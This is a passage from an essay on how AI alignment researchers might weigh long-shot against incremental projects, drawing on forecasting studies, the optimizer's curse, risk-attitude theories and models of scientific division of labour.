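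| Superalignment | Learn to control superintelligent AI within four years | 2023–2024 | OpenAI disbanded the team | Experiments on weak supervision; a large sparse autoencoder |
| Safeguarded AI | Give AI systems mathematical assurances of safety | Since 2024 | ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand; the tools are unfinished | Tools for checking software and hardware, still in development |

The table does not show a success rate of zero out of eight. Other researchers continue agent foundations and complete reverse-engineering, ARIA is still building its tools, and the three theory-led agendas marked "unfinished" may still succeed. The total also depends on how one divides the work. It would change if Gao's research were counted separately from DeepMind's, or if the two parts of Safeguarded AI were counted separately.

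Even eight clear failures would be too few to rule out a 10% success rate. If each project had an independent 10% chance of success, all eight would fail 43% of the time. The chance that every project fails drops below 5% only with 29 or more projects.

The projects are also not independent, because several people worked on more than one and rapid progress in AI changed several plans. That progress left MIRI doubtful that agent foundations would produce results in time, gave the DeepMind team more interesting models to study, and made ARIA's specialised AI seem unnecessary. A future slowdown could make similar projects last longer.

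The choice of cases also biases the record. These projects are well known because they had prominent leaders, unusual aims or a lot of money, while many small projects ended without anyone writing about them. Leaving those out probably makes long shots look better than they are. But an ambitious idea that works can become an ordinary part of training or testing, and people may then forget that it was a long shot, which biases the record the other way.

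Why these projects stopped is more informative than how many did. The experiments on sparse autoencoders contradicted a technical prediction, but OpenAI's team lost its leaders and institutional support, and ARIA's strand was no longer needed once general models improved. A researcher who estimates only the chance that an idea is sound will miss the risks that it loses support or stops being needed. If an idea has a 20% chance of working, a 50% chance of keeping its support for long enough and a 60% chance of still being needed, and these are independent, the project has a 6% chance of success.

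## Correcting the odds for overconfidence

Multiplying the chances that an idea works, keeps its support and stays useful gives a sensible answer only if each estimate is realistic. People tend to overestimate the odds for their own projects. In the two-project example, a researcher who gives the long shot a 5% chance can be too high by a factor of two, but not much more, before the true chance falls below the 2.4% break-even point.

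### Forecasts and results

Few alignment long shots have finished, so the best evidence comes from other kinds of project. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, asked the scientists leading 4,443 newly registered trials how likely it was that the treatment would show a statistically significant benefit on the trial's main measure, that the trial would recruit all its planned patients, and that it would finish by the planned date. Of those scientists, 740 replied.

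Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked researchers to estimate the chance that papers they had just submitted to NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, would be accepted. The question mentioned that the conference had accepted about 21% of papers over the previous four years, but the median of the 9,907 forecasts was 70%.

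| Who made the forecast | Outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened | Forecast divided by result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial leaders | Significant benefit on the main measure | 59.6% | 43.3% | 1.4 |
| Trial leaders | Full recruitment | 78.8% | 42.7% | 1.8 |
| Trial leaders | Finished on time | 72.2% | 13.4% | 5.4 |
| Paper authors | Acceptance | 67.7% | 25.8% | 2.6 |

The trial results cover only projects with known outcomes: 104 for the main measure, 281 for recruitment and 536 for timing. Only about one in six of the trial leaders replied, they weren't rewarded for accuracy, and some may have wanted to sound confident. Even so, those who replied would have been more accurate about recruitment and timing if they had answered 50% every time. The timing error is the most worrying for alignment, where a late result may be worth little.

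Independent inventors resemble researchers pursuing a long shot, because their odds are low and their rewards very uneven. Åstebro (2003), in *The Return to Independent Invention*, studied 1,091 inventions, of which 7–9% reached the market. Of the 75 that did, 60% lost money and six returned more than 1,400%. So only about 30 of the 1,091 reached the market without losing money.

*Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (2007) examined what inventors do after an expert evaluation advises them to stop. The survey covered 780 Canadian inventors, according to The Long and Short's *Ideas Aren't Everything*. Afterward, 29% kept spending money on the invention and 51% kept spending time on it. Optimists spent 166% more than pessimists, and inventors who had already spent more were more likely to persist.

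Some people may persist with a long shot because they enjoy gambling for a large prize, even if their forecast is accurate. *Skewness seeking* (Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto, 2015) tested this explanation in a laboratory with students and executives. Both groups took more risk when a lottery offered a small chance of a large prize, but the study found no sign that a love of risk explained it. The remaining explanations are optimism and a tendency to give small probabilities too much weight, either of which would make a long shot look better than it is.

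Alignment researchers may make larger errors than trial leaders or paper authors. A trial or a paper has a clear result within a few years and thousands of similar cases to compare it with, while an ambitious alignment project may have neither. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report on correcting expert forecasts, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) noted that weather forecasters avoid overconfidence because they see the result of every forecast. In their own tests, people were more overconfident about subjects they knew less about.

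Some evidence suggests that low estimates need less correction. In Rastogi and colleagues' survey, authors who gave their paper up to a 35% chance of acceptance were about right, and the error came from those who gave higher figures. Someone who gives a project only a 5% chance may likewise have allowed for failure already. But 5% could still be too high, because it could be several times the usual success rate of long shots, whereas 35% was not far above the conference's usual acceptance rate.

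### Planning from the details of one's own case

Kahneman and Tversky traced much of the error to what they called an internal approach. A planner thinks through the parts of a project, finds no single problem likely to stop it, and concludes that it will probably go well. But even if each problem is unlikely, the chance that at least one occurs can be high. If ten independent problems each have a 7% chance of delaying a project, the chance of finishing on time is 48%.

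Planners who know this often add a margin, but they usually add too little because they start from their original figure. *Using evidence when planning for trial recruitment* quotes a blunter rule used by clinical researchers, Muench's Third Law, which is to divide the number of promised cases by at least ten.

Kahneman and Tversky recommended an external approach, in which the planner asks how similar projects turned out. People tend to neglect this information when a case seems unique. Researchers with original ideas for alignment know their projects in detail and are deeply involved in them, which makes those projects more likely to seem unique. Kahneman and Tversky also compared such errors to visual illusions, which remain convincing to people who know about them.

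### Choosing the project that looks best

A researcher can also overestimate a project's chances when her estimates are right on average. Suppose she considers several long shots, each with a true 2% chance of a result worth 100. Each has an expected value of 2, slightly less than the incremental project's 2.4. She doesn't know the true chance and is equally likely to estimate 1% or 3% for each long shot. She then picks the one with the highest estimate.

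| Long shots considered | Chance that at least one seems better than the incremental project | Average of her highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 75% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 97% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 3.0% |

With five long shots to choose from, she almost always finds one that seems to beat the incremental project, although none of them does.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that it applies to any set of unbiased estimates. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, but its true value is no higher. The chosen option is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the best option, whose error averages zero.

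The effect grows with the number of options. If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the estimate for the best-looking option is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. The effect shrinks as the options' true values move apart, a conclusion that Smith and Winkler (2007) kept when they corrected some of their simulated figures.

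Overconfidence can inflate the odds of a long shot by a larger factor than those of an incremental project. A researcher could easily estimate a 1% chance at 5%, which is five times too high, but her estimate of an 80% chance can be at most 1.25 times too high, because it can't exceed 100%. When she compares the two projects, the long shot is therefore more likely to come out ahead because of an error. The same selection for overestimates happens among researchers. If fifty of them consider an agenda and only the most hopeful one joins, her estimate is probably too high even if the average of all fifty is right.

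### Starting from comparable projects

The remedy for both problems is to move the estimate towards the results of similar projects. In Benjamin and colleagues' data, 27.3% of more than 7,000 similar trials had finished on time. If every trial leader had given that figure as their chance of finishing on time, the average squared error of their forecasts would have fallen from 0.52 to 0.14, even though only 13.4% of their own trials finished on time.

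A researcher first has to choose which projects to compare the new one with. A broad group contains more cases, but they resemble the new project less. When projects seem too different to compare, Kahneman and Tversky suggest changing the question. A researcher could ask how often research programmes reach the main goal they announced, or by how much they overrun, instead of whether a particular theory of neural networks will succeed. The record of the eight alignment programmes described above is too short to distinguish a base rate of 1% from one of several percent.

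Next, the researcher adjusts the base rate for what is special about the new project. Suppose that 1% of comparable long shots succeed, and that this one has produced an encouraging early result. Suppose also that 60% of projects that eventually succeed produce such a result, compared with 20% of those that fail, so the result is three times as likely if the project will succeed. Out of 10,000 comparable projects, 100 will succeed, and 60 of those will have the early result. Of the 9,900 that will fail, 1,980 will have it too. The chance of success for a project with the early result is therefore 60 ÷ 2,040, or about 2.9%.

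This is well below the claimed 5% but just above the 2.4% break-even point. The next table shows how the answer changes with the base rate and the strength of the evidence.

| Base rate | No special evidence | Evidence 3 times likelier if the project will succeed | Evidence 5 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| 2% | 2% | 5.8% | 9.3% |

At a base rate of 1%, the evidence has to be at least 2.4 times more likely if the project will succeed than if it will fail for the long shot to break even, and 5.2 times more likely to justify the original 5% estimate. An elegant theory or an enthusiastic team is weak evidence, because many projects that fail have those too. A researcher should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If her base rate comes only from projects that had an encouraging early result, she cannot raise the odds because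 hers has one.

A cruder correction is to divide the claimed chance by the factor by which such forecasts are typically too high. The conference authors' forecasts were nearly three times too high. If the long shot's true chance is a third of the claimed 5%, or about 1.7%, its expected value is 1.7 and the incremental project is better. When two reasonable corrections lead to different choices, the researcher does not know which project is better, and a quick test of the long shot's riskiest assumption may be more useful than further work on the estimate.

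The estimated value of a success needs correcting too. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of an editor who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, when similar books sell 4,000 on average. If the editor can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, a rough measure of predictability is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is the average plus 60% of the gap between the average and the editor's estimate, which gives 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

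The same method could change the choice between the two projects. Suppose successes of comparable long shots are worth 20 on average, and researchers can pick the more valuable of two future results 75% of the time. The predictability is then 0.5, and the corrected value of the long shot's success is 20 + 0.5 × (100 − 20) = 60 instead of 100. At a 2.9% chance of success, its expected value is about 1.8, less than the incremental project's. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had systematically tested their procedure. For alignment, both the average value and the predictability would be guesses.

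### Asking informed outsiders

Outsiders can suggest comparable projects that the researcher has overlooked, and their advice can be cheap. In *The Social Rate of Return to Canada's Inventor's Assistance Program*, Åstebro and Bernhardt examined a service that evaluated more than 11,000 inventions in 20 years. In 1995 it charged 262 Canadian dollars per evaluation, about half the cost. Åstebro and Bernhardt's most plausible estimate of the service's yearly return to society was 36–70%.

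The researcher should ask outsiders for their estimates early, because Adomdza (2004) found that the longer inventors had worked on an invention, the more likely they were to discount expert advice about it. She should also keep her own estimate private until the outsiders have given theirs, so that it does not influence them.

Outsiders can be overconfident too. Benjamin and colleagues describe an earlier study of neurology trials in which independent experts were as optimistic about the treatments as the trials' own investigators. An outsider who shares the researcher's assumptions about AI may do little to correct the researcher's odds.

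Researchers do seem to know which of their projects are better, even when they overestimate them all. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked 1,342 researchers to rank the papers they had submitted to ICML 2023, another leading machine-learning conference. Over the next 16 months, the papers that authors ranked first received about 20 citations on average, twice as many as those they ranked last. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had at least one author who had ranked them first. The authors' rankings predicted citations better than the reviewers' scores did.

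Those authors were ranking finished papers, which are easier to judge than proposals. Still, a researcher might reasonably trust her own ranking of several long shots but use comparable projects and outsiders' opinions to estimate the odds that any of them will succeed.

### The defence of overconfidence

Correcting everyone's overconfidence could harm a field. If most long shots fail but a few benefit everyone, the field may need people who overestimate their chances, because realistic people would choose something safer. The inventions Åstebro studied earned an average return of 11.4%, more than a safe investment would have paid, even though most lost money. If every inventor had looked at the odds and given up, the six great successes would never have happened.

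People may also give up too easily because creative work feels difficult. Lucas and Nordgren (2015) argue that this feeling leads people to expect few further ideas and underestimate the value of persisting. Optimism could offset that mistake, but Nesta's *Optimism and Entrepreneurship* says it can help at some steps of starting a business and hinder at others.

A person can work on a long shot while stating honest odds, as Christiano did at ARC with his 10% estimate. Someone who gives the long shot in the example a 5% chance has a good reason to choose it and would gain nothing by believing the chance is 50%. Kahneman and Tversky considered the objection that corrected forecasts almost never predict an exceptional outcome. They answered that a fallible forecaster can correctly predict a few exceptional outcomes only by wrongly predicting many others. A researcher doesn't need to predict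 success to decide that an attempt is worthwhile.

Realistic odds also help after the project has started. *Failing to Learn from Failure* used company data and an experiment with 205 entrepreneurs, and found that the more optimistic ones were less likely to revise their expectations after negative feedback, and revised them less when they did. An alignment researcher who reacts the same way could spend years on an idea after the evidence suggests it won't work. Inflated odds also mislead other people. If every applicant claims a 30% chance of success, a funder cannot tell a 2% project from a 10% one.

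These studies follow individuals, so they cannot show whether a field with more optimists makes more discoveries. Some people may also be unable to spend years on something they expect to fail. They could review the odds honestly at fixed dates and try not to think about them in between. If honest estimates leave too few people willing to try, funders can offer better terms to those who do.

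## Deciding how much risk to accept, for the world and for oneself

Two researchers can agree that the long shot has a 5% chance of success and still choose differently, because one will accept more risk. A risk-neutral researcher picks the long shot because its expected value is 5, compared with 2.4 for the incremental project. Whether she should be risk-neutral depends on whose interests she is considering, since the world can bear the failure of one project more easily than the person who spent five years on it can.

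### The case for altruistic risk neutrality

People have good reason to avoid large risks with their own money, because each extra dollar buys something less important than the last. Carl Shulman argues in *Salary or startup?* (80,000 Hours, 2012) that helping other people is different. A tenth Ferrari adds little to its owner's life, but a tenth vaccine protects another child. A donor can therefore value a one-in-ten chance of giving $10,000 as highly as giving $1,000 for certain, as long as her donations are small relative to what the cause needs.

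Shulman showed how much this matters with figures from the economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward, who followed American start-ups that had raised venture capital. The founding team's shares were worth $9.2 million on average, but less than $1 million in two-thirds of the companies. For founders who wanted the money for themselves, the gamble was worth as much as a guaranteed $2.0 million, $0.9 million or $0.6 million, depending on how strongly they disliked risk. Founders who planned to give the money away could value it at close to the full $9.2 million.

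The same reasoning applies to research. If one result reduces the risk from AI ten times as much as another, it is ten times as valuable, whatever its author has already achieved. 80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious* adds that other people's caution leaves good long shots neglected. Its example is an official who funds programmes with a 10% chance of an amazing outcome and would probably lose the job after five failures. Five independent programmes of this kind would all fail 59% of the time, so a sensible official might avoid them even when each is an excellent bet for the public.

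### The researcher's own interests

Suppose a researcher's reward, in pay, reputation and job prospects, is proportional to the value of her result, and her personal utility (how much good the reward does her) is the square root of that reward. Four times the reward is then only twice as good for her.

- The long shot gives her an expected utility of 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. A certain reward of 0.5² = 0.25 would be just as good.
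- The incremental project gives her 0.80 × √3, or about 1.39, which is as good as a certain reward of 1.92.

The incremental project is worth nearly eight times as much to her as the long shot, although its expected value is less than half the long shot's.

This calculation assumes she has nothing else to live on. Savings or a partner's income would give her secure resources, which are the same whether or not the project succeeds. The next table gives the certain reward that would be as good for her as each project. Her secure resources are in the same units as the reward.

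| Secure resources | Long shot | Incremental project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 2.34 |
| 9 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 3.73 | 2.39 |
| 100 | 4.19 | 2.40 |

The two projects appeal to her equally when her reward for a long-shot success is about 9 units, three times her reward for an incremental success. Above that, she prefers the long shot, even though its odds and its value to the world haven't changed.

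An employer can achieve this with a smaller sum by guaranteeing a minimum reward. If the employer tops up the reward for any failed project to 1.4 units, a little under half the reward for an incremental success, a researcher without savings slightly prefers the long shot. The guarantee narrows the gap between failure and an ordinary success, whereas savings leave the gap at 3 units but make it matter less.

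These figures favour the long shot because they assume that a researcher's reward grows in proportion to the result's value to the world, and few researchers would earn 33 times as much for a result worth 33 times as much. If her personal reward for the long shot's success is only 10 units, its expected reward is 0.5, against 2.4 for the incremental project, and no amount of savings reverses that order. An employer could still remove the conflict between her interests and the world's by paying her the same for a failure as for an ordinary success.

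80,000 Hours recommends aiming for "good enough" in one's personal life and taking risks with one's impact. It suggests first building up savings, skills and health, and keeping a backup plan, as Bill Gates did by making sure he could return to Harvard if Microsoft failed. How much a failure harms a researcher also depends on how senior she is. Protecting herself also benefits the world, because she can try again if she is still able to work. Four independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, have a 19% chance of producing at least one success.

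### Overlapping successes

Christiano (2013), in *Risk aversion and investment (for altruists)*, argued that a donor has some reason to avoid financial risk even if her money is a tiny part of the total, contrary to the usual argument. Donors tend to hold similar investments, so if one loses 10% in a year, the others probably do too, and her money grows most when charities already have plenty. Her attitude to risk should therefore depend on how quickly the returns to charitable spending diminish as all donors together give more. Christiano still favoured risky investments, because their average returns were so much higher and he expected the returns to most charitable work to diminish slowly.

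If many long shots in research rest on one assumption, they will either fail together or succeed together and partly duplicate one another. Tomasik (2013), an essay on risk in charitable giving, describes two altruists who are each considering a start-up with a 3% chance of earning them $10 million. If money beyond the first $10 million would do much less good, they should join different start-ups. Assuming the outcomes are independent, this raises the chance that at least one of them succeeds from 3% to 5.9%.

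Overlap is a smaller problem for independent long shots. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 20% and each of two results would halve whatever risk remains. The first success would cut the risk by 10 percentage points and the second by only 5. But if each project has an independent 5% chance of success, both succeed only one time in 400, so overlap reduces the second project's expected value very little.

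A single large success could also bring diminishing returns. Tomasik guessed that $1 billion would be at most about 300 to 500 times as valuable to him as $1 million, because he could not find hundreds of projects as good as the first few. If returns to research diminished at the same rate, a success 33 times as large as the incremental one would be worth at most 18 to 23 times as much. With a 5% chance of success, the long shot needs to be worth 16 times as much to break even, so it would probably still be the better choice, though by a much smaller margin.

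80,000 Hours illustrates the effect of scale with two trades. It considers it reasonable to give up a guaranteed $2 million in donations for a 20% chance of $20 million, but doubts that anyone should give up a guaranteed $2 billion for a 20% chance of $10 billion. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because the first trade doubles the expected amount and the second leaves it unchanged. Even slightly diminishing returns would rule out the second.

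### Projects that could do harm

The case for taking more risk applies to projects that at worst achieve nothing. Even with a 2% chance of an outcome worth −100, the long shot would have the higher expected value, so a strictly risk-neutral researcher would choose it. But 80,000 Hours would tell her to change the project so that it can't do serious harm, or to drop it if she can't.

The stricter rule makes sense partly because her estimates may be wrong. People who overestimate their chances of success may also underestimate the harm they could do, and a chance of harm only slightly above 2% would make the incremental project the better choice. But banning any project that might cause harm would rule out much alignment research, since many results could help someone build more capable systems. A researcher could reasonably reserve the rule for harms that are severe and hard to reverse, and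 subtract smaller harms from the project's expected value.

### Wanting to make a difference oneself

A researcher with a secure salary may still dislike the long shot because she would probably look back on years of work that changed nothing. *Donating to high risk high reward charities* describes a similar reluctance among effective altruists, donors who try to do the most good they can with their money. They tended to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation, which could save a life for around $3,000, to riskier bets such as MIRI.

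Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that this preference can conflict with wanting the world to go well. One of their examples depends on a fair coin toss. The table uses their figures, with a bonus of 2 for project B.

| Choice | Value of the world if heads | Value of the world if tails | What the person adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | Nothing |
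| Project A | 20 | 10 | 10 either way |
| Project B | 10 | 22 | 0 or 22 |

Suppose the world is equally likely to end up at a value of 10 or 20 with project A, and at 10 or 22 with project B. Project B stochastically dominates project A, which means that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Anyone who cares only about the world should choose project B. A researcher who dislikes risk in her own contribution may still choose project A, because it is certain to add 10, while project B is equally likely to add 22 or nothing. If her utility is the square root of what she adds, her expected utility is 3.16 with project A and 2.35 with project B.

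The harm can be certain when several people choose this way. In another of the paper's examples, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe and a risky way to save lives. The safe way saves two people but does a little harm. The risky way saves four people or none, and exactly one of the two men's risky attempts would work. They save four people whether both play safe or both take the risk, but playing safe also does some harm. Each may still play safe to be sure that he himself has saved someone.

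Alignment researchers could face the same choice if two rival theories of neural networks were equally plausible and one had to be right. If two researchers each develop a different theory, one of them will have wasted the effort, but the field will have the right theory.

Greaves and colleagues suggest that people who want to make a difference may be seeking a more meaningful life, which is a separate aim from benevolence, but they stop short of calling the desire immoral. A researcher can treat this desire as a personal interest, like income, and decide how much expected value she will give up for it. She could also take satisfaction in what her group achieves, since people who dislike risk only in their joint contribution avoid Rio and Renzo's mistake within the group. If fifty researchers each have an independent 5% chance of success, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds.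 But if she would lose motivation without successes of her own, she is less likely to succeed at a long shot than someone who wouldn't, and her estimate should reflect this.

### Buchak's defence of risk aversion

People may have reasons to avoid risk besides diminishing returns. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), the philosopher Lara Buchak compares a risky start-up with a stable job. Two people may agree about the odds and the value of every outcome, but one may care more about what happens if things go badly. Buchak argues that both attitudes are rational.

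In her theory, a person applies a risk function, r, to each probability before multiplying it by the value. A project that yields a value v with probability p, and otherwise nothing, is worth r(p) × v. For a person who squares the probabilities, the long shot is worth 0.05² × 100 = 0.25 and the incremental project 0.80² × 3 = 1.92. These match the figures from the square-root calculation, because squaring p × √v gives p² × v. But here they apply to the good of the world, so a secure salary would not change them.

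However, the calculation considers only the project's result. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) compares three programmes with the same expected value. One reduces the chance of a disaster, one provides a small, reliable benefit, and one raises the chance of an extraordinarily good outcome. A person who gives extra weight to bad outcomes prefers them in that order, because preventing a disaster improves the worst cases. Alignment research mostly aims to prevent a disaster, so this kind of risk aversion can favour it.

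Suppose that in the two-project example the only possible outcomes are a catastrophe, with a 20% chance, and safety, with an 80% chance. Let each unit stand for 0.1 percentage points off the chance of a catastrophe, so a successful long shot cuts it to 10% and a successful incremental project cuts it to 19.7%. After allowing for failure, the long shot raises the chance of safety to 80.5% and the incremental project raises it to 80.24%. Squaring these probabilities gives 64.8% and 64.4%, so the risk-averse person also chooses the long shot. Any risk function that rises with the probability gives the same ranking. Under Buchak's theory, the long shot's low odds are therefore not enough by themselves to favour the incremental project, but other benefits of that project could favour it if they mattered in the worst cases.

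Buchak treats ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, as a separate attitude. At equal expected value, someone with this attitude prefers the reliable programme to both of the others. Suppose the long shot's chance of success could be anywhere from 1% to 9%, and the incremental project's anywhere from 75% to 85%. The long shot's expected value then ranges from 1 to 9, and the incremental project's from 2.25 to 2.55. One common rule takes a weighted average of each project's lowest and highest expected values. By this rule, the incremental project ranks higher only if the researcher puts more than about 84% of the weight on the lowest. Greaves and colleagues object that people usually apply ambiguity aversion to their own contribution, which can lead groups to make the same mistake as Rio and Renzo.

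### Very small probabilities

Maximising expected value leads to the strangest choices when the odds are minute and the stakes are enormous. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for a person's wallet and promises an astronomically large benefit in return. However unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise, they can name a benefit so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) finds the rule of maximising expected value plausible in many ordinary cases but less so in cases like this. He argues that if people are uncertain enough about everything else that affects the outcome, choosing by stochastic dominance supports most of the same sensible choices and avoids most of the strange ones.

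The possibility of harm, correlated failure and ambiguous odds all matter at a 5% chance of success, but distrust of tiny probabilities matters only at far lower odds. The choice between the two projects also doesn't depend on enormous stakes. The long shot is the better choice because its success is worth 33 times as much as the incremental project's, and that ratio is the same whether a catastrophe would kill a million people or everyone.

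A researcher's own chance of changing the final outcome is smaller. Christiano's estimate implies that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of a takeover by about 0.4 percentage points. If twenty researchers (an invented number) shared the credit equally, each would have a 1-in-5,000 chance of making the difference. People fasten their seat belts on journeys where the chance of a crash is lower than that. By contrast, Greaves and colleagues imagine a donor whose $1,000 has perhaps a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of preventing human extinction. They add that ignoring tiny chances of making a difference causes problems much like those of risk aversion. If all twenty researchers treated 1 in 5,000 as zero and left, the world would lose the whole 0.4-point reduction in risk.

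No project can remove more than the whole risk, so this comparison also rules out long shots with extremely low odds. If one unit is a 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, removing a 20% risk entirely is worth 200 units, and a long shot with less than a 1.2% chance of success can't match the incremental project.

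## Working out what the field's mix of projects needs next

The best project for one researcher can be a poor choice for the next, because what a person adds to a line of work depends on how many people are already doing it. A researcher who wants the whole field to succeed therefore has to compare what one more person would add to each line of work.

### How many people a long shot can use

Suppose each researcher in a group faces the choice in the two-project example. Each attempt at the long shot has an independent 5% chance of solving the same problem, and a second solution adds nothing. The incremental projects do not overlap, so each adds 2.4 on average. The nth person to attempt the long shot makes a difference only if the other n − 1 all fail, and so adds 5 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ on average.

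The first person to attempt the long shot adds 5, the fifteenth adds 2.44 and the sixteenth adds 2.32. Fifteen people should therefore attempt it, with a 54% chance that at least one succeeds, and everyone else should do incremental work. This number is the same whether the field has 50 people or 5,000, provided the field does not run short of good incremental projects. If it does, more people should try the long shot. In a field of 100 where each further incremental project is worth 1% less than the one before, the number rises to 29.

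The next table changes the long shot's odds and the value of its success, and keeps the incremental projects at 2.4 each.

| Chance of success per attempt | Value of a success | People who should attempt it | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 3% | 100 | 8 | 22% |
| 5% | 100 | 15 | 54% |
| 10% | 100 | 14 | 77% |
| 20% | 100 | 10 | 89% |
| 5% | 50 | 1 | 5% |
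| 5% | 200 | 28 | 76% |

When the odds are between 2% and 5%, a small error in estimating them changes the answer from nobody to fifteen people. At higher odds the number falls again, because a few attempts will probably be enough.

Whether attempts are independent matters as much as their individual odds of success. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. If all twenty depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being true, and would all succeed if it were, that chance drops to 5%. Most real cases lie in between. Each attempt in the table below also has a 5% chance of success on its own.

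| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Chance that each attempt works if it is | People who should attempt it | Chance of at least one success with 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared assumption | 5% | 15 | 64% |
| 50% | 10% | 7 | 44% |
| 25% | 20% | 4 | 25% |
| 5% | 100% | 1 | 5% |

A field can need more people on long shots even when one long shot already has too many. In the 25% case, with four people already at work, a fifth adds only 2.0 and would do more good on an incremental project. But someone who attacks the same problem from a different assumption, with the same odds, adds 4.3.

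### Kitcher's division of labour

The philosopher Philip Kitcher raised the general problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), with a thought experiment about chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They all agree that X-ray crystallography is more likely to work than guessing and building models, so each of them sensibly chooses crystallography. They are still working on the problem, because only model-building could have solved it.

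In the simplest version of his model, a method used by n people has a p × (1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ) chance of success. Here p is the method's chance with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly extra people help. If at most one of the methods can work, a community of N people does best by assigning this many to the better method:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k

Suppose crystallography has a ceiling of 60%, model-building has a ceiling of 30%, and k is 0.1. A community of six should put everyone on crystallography. A community of 20 should put 13 people on crystallography and seven on model-building. That split gives a 59% chance of success, compared with 52% if all 20 work on crystallography. With 100 people, the best split is close to even, even though crystallography is twice as promising, because more people would add almost nothing to either method.

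Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that the forces needed to move continents were impossibly large, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for this even if du Toit's own choice was irrational.

### Whether the pursuit of credit produces a good mix

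Nobody assigns scientists to methods, but Kitcher found that personal ambition can bring them closer to the ideal split. Suppose each chemist wants a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. Some will then leave the crowded method for a less promising one with fewer rivals. In the 20-person example, 18 end up on the more promising method and two on the other, which gives a 56% chance of success. That is higher than if all 20 used the same method, but lower than with the ideal split.

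Michael Strevens, another philosopher, used a similar argument to explain why science gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Society gains little when someone discovers the same thing again, so rewarding the second discoverer would encourage duplicated work.

Prizes can also attract too many people to a long shot. If the first person to succeed in the two-project example receives credit worth the full 100 units, 34 people will attempt the long shot before their average share falls below 2.4. That is more than the 15 the group needs, because each newcomer's chance of winning comes partly at the expense of the others. Real credit is rarely that large, and *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* attributes part of scientists' caution to others being unable to observe their risk and effort.

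Some methods produce almost nothing until enough people work on them together. Kitcher models this with an S-shaped curve. Suppose 100 people all use the better method, and either method needs 20 people to reach its full potential. The neglected method reaches 0.7% of its potential with one person and half with ten. With the same ceilings as before, someone who switches alone lowers their chance of winning the prize from 0.6% to 0.2%, but each member of a group of ten that switches together has a 1.5% chance. Kitcher concludes that a laboratory director who can move a whole team may help a large community that is stuck on one method. The calculation that gave fifteen people is misleading for such a project because it assumes that the first person adds the most.

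Kitcher's model also assumes that prize-seekers know how many people use each method and how likely each method is to work. He defends this as an idealisation of the rough judgements scientists already make. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon are more critical. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a description of Weisberg's research, reports that slightly weakening two key assumptions makes Kitcher's and Strevens's models behave in qualitatively different ways. The models show that the pursuit of credit can produce a useful mix of projects, but they are poor evidence that it has done so in any particular field.

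### How long to keep a rival approach alive

A community also has to decide when to give up on an approach. Kevin Zollman modelled researchers who see the results of the colleagues they are connected to and use whichever of two methods currently looks better. When everyone sees every result, the whole community can drop the better method after a few unlucky early trials, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

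A method that works 60% of the time will succeed in three or fewer of its first ten trials about 5% of the time. If ten groups all rely on the same ten trials, there is about a 5% chance that all are misled. If each relies on its own trials, it is practically certain that at least one will carry on with the method. Zollman found that slower communication or more stubborn researchers can protect the better method, but that combining the two can keep a community from ever agreeing. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, for example when it is difficult to tell which of two methods is better.

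Alignment problems are often hard in this sense. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on complete reverse-engineering, Gao continued, so the field might still find out whether the team had stopped too early. The argument supports keeping people on a doubtful approach, but only a few are needed.

Simulation studies reach different conclusions about how much researchers should try to differ from one another. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, argue against Weisberg and Muldoon that deliberately seeking novel approaches need not be the best way to search. In *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, a mixed population of simulated scientists always did better than the worst single-strategy population on every measure, including reproducibility and the time taken to find the true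 model. This is a modest advantage, but it makes a mixture a sensible hedge when nobody knows which strategy is best.

### Evidence that a mature science is too cautious

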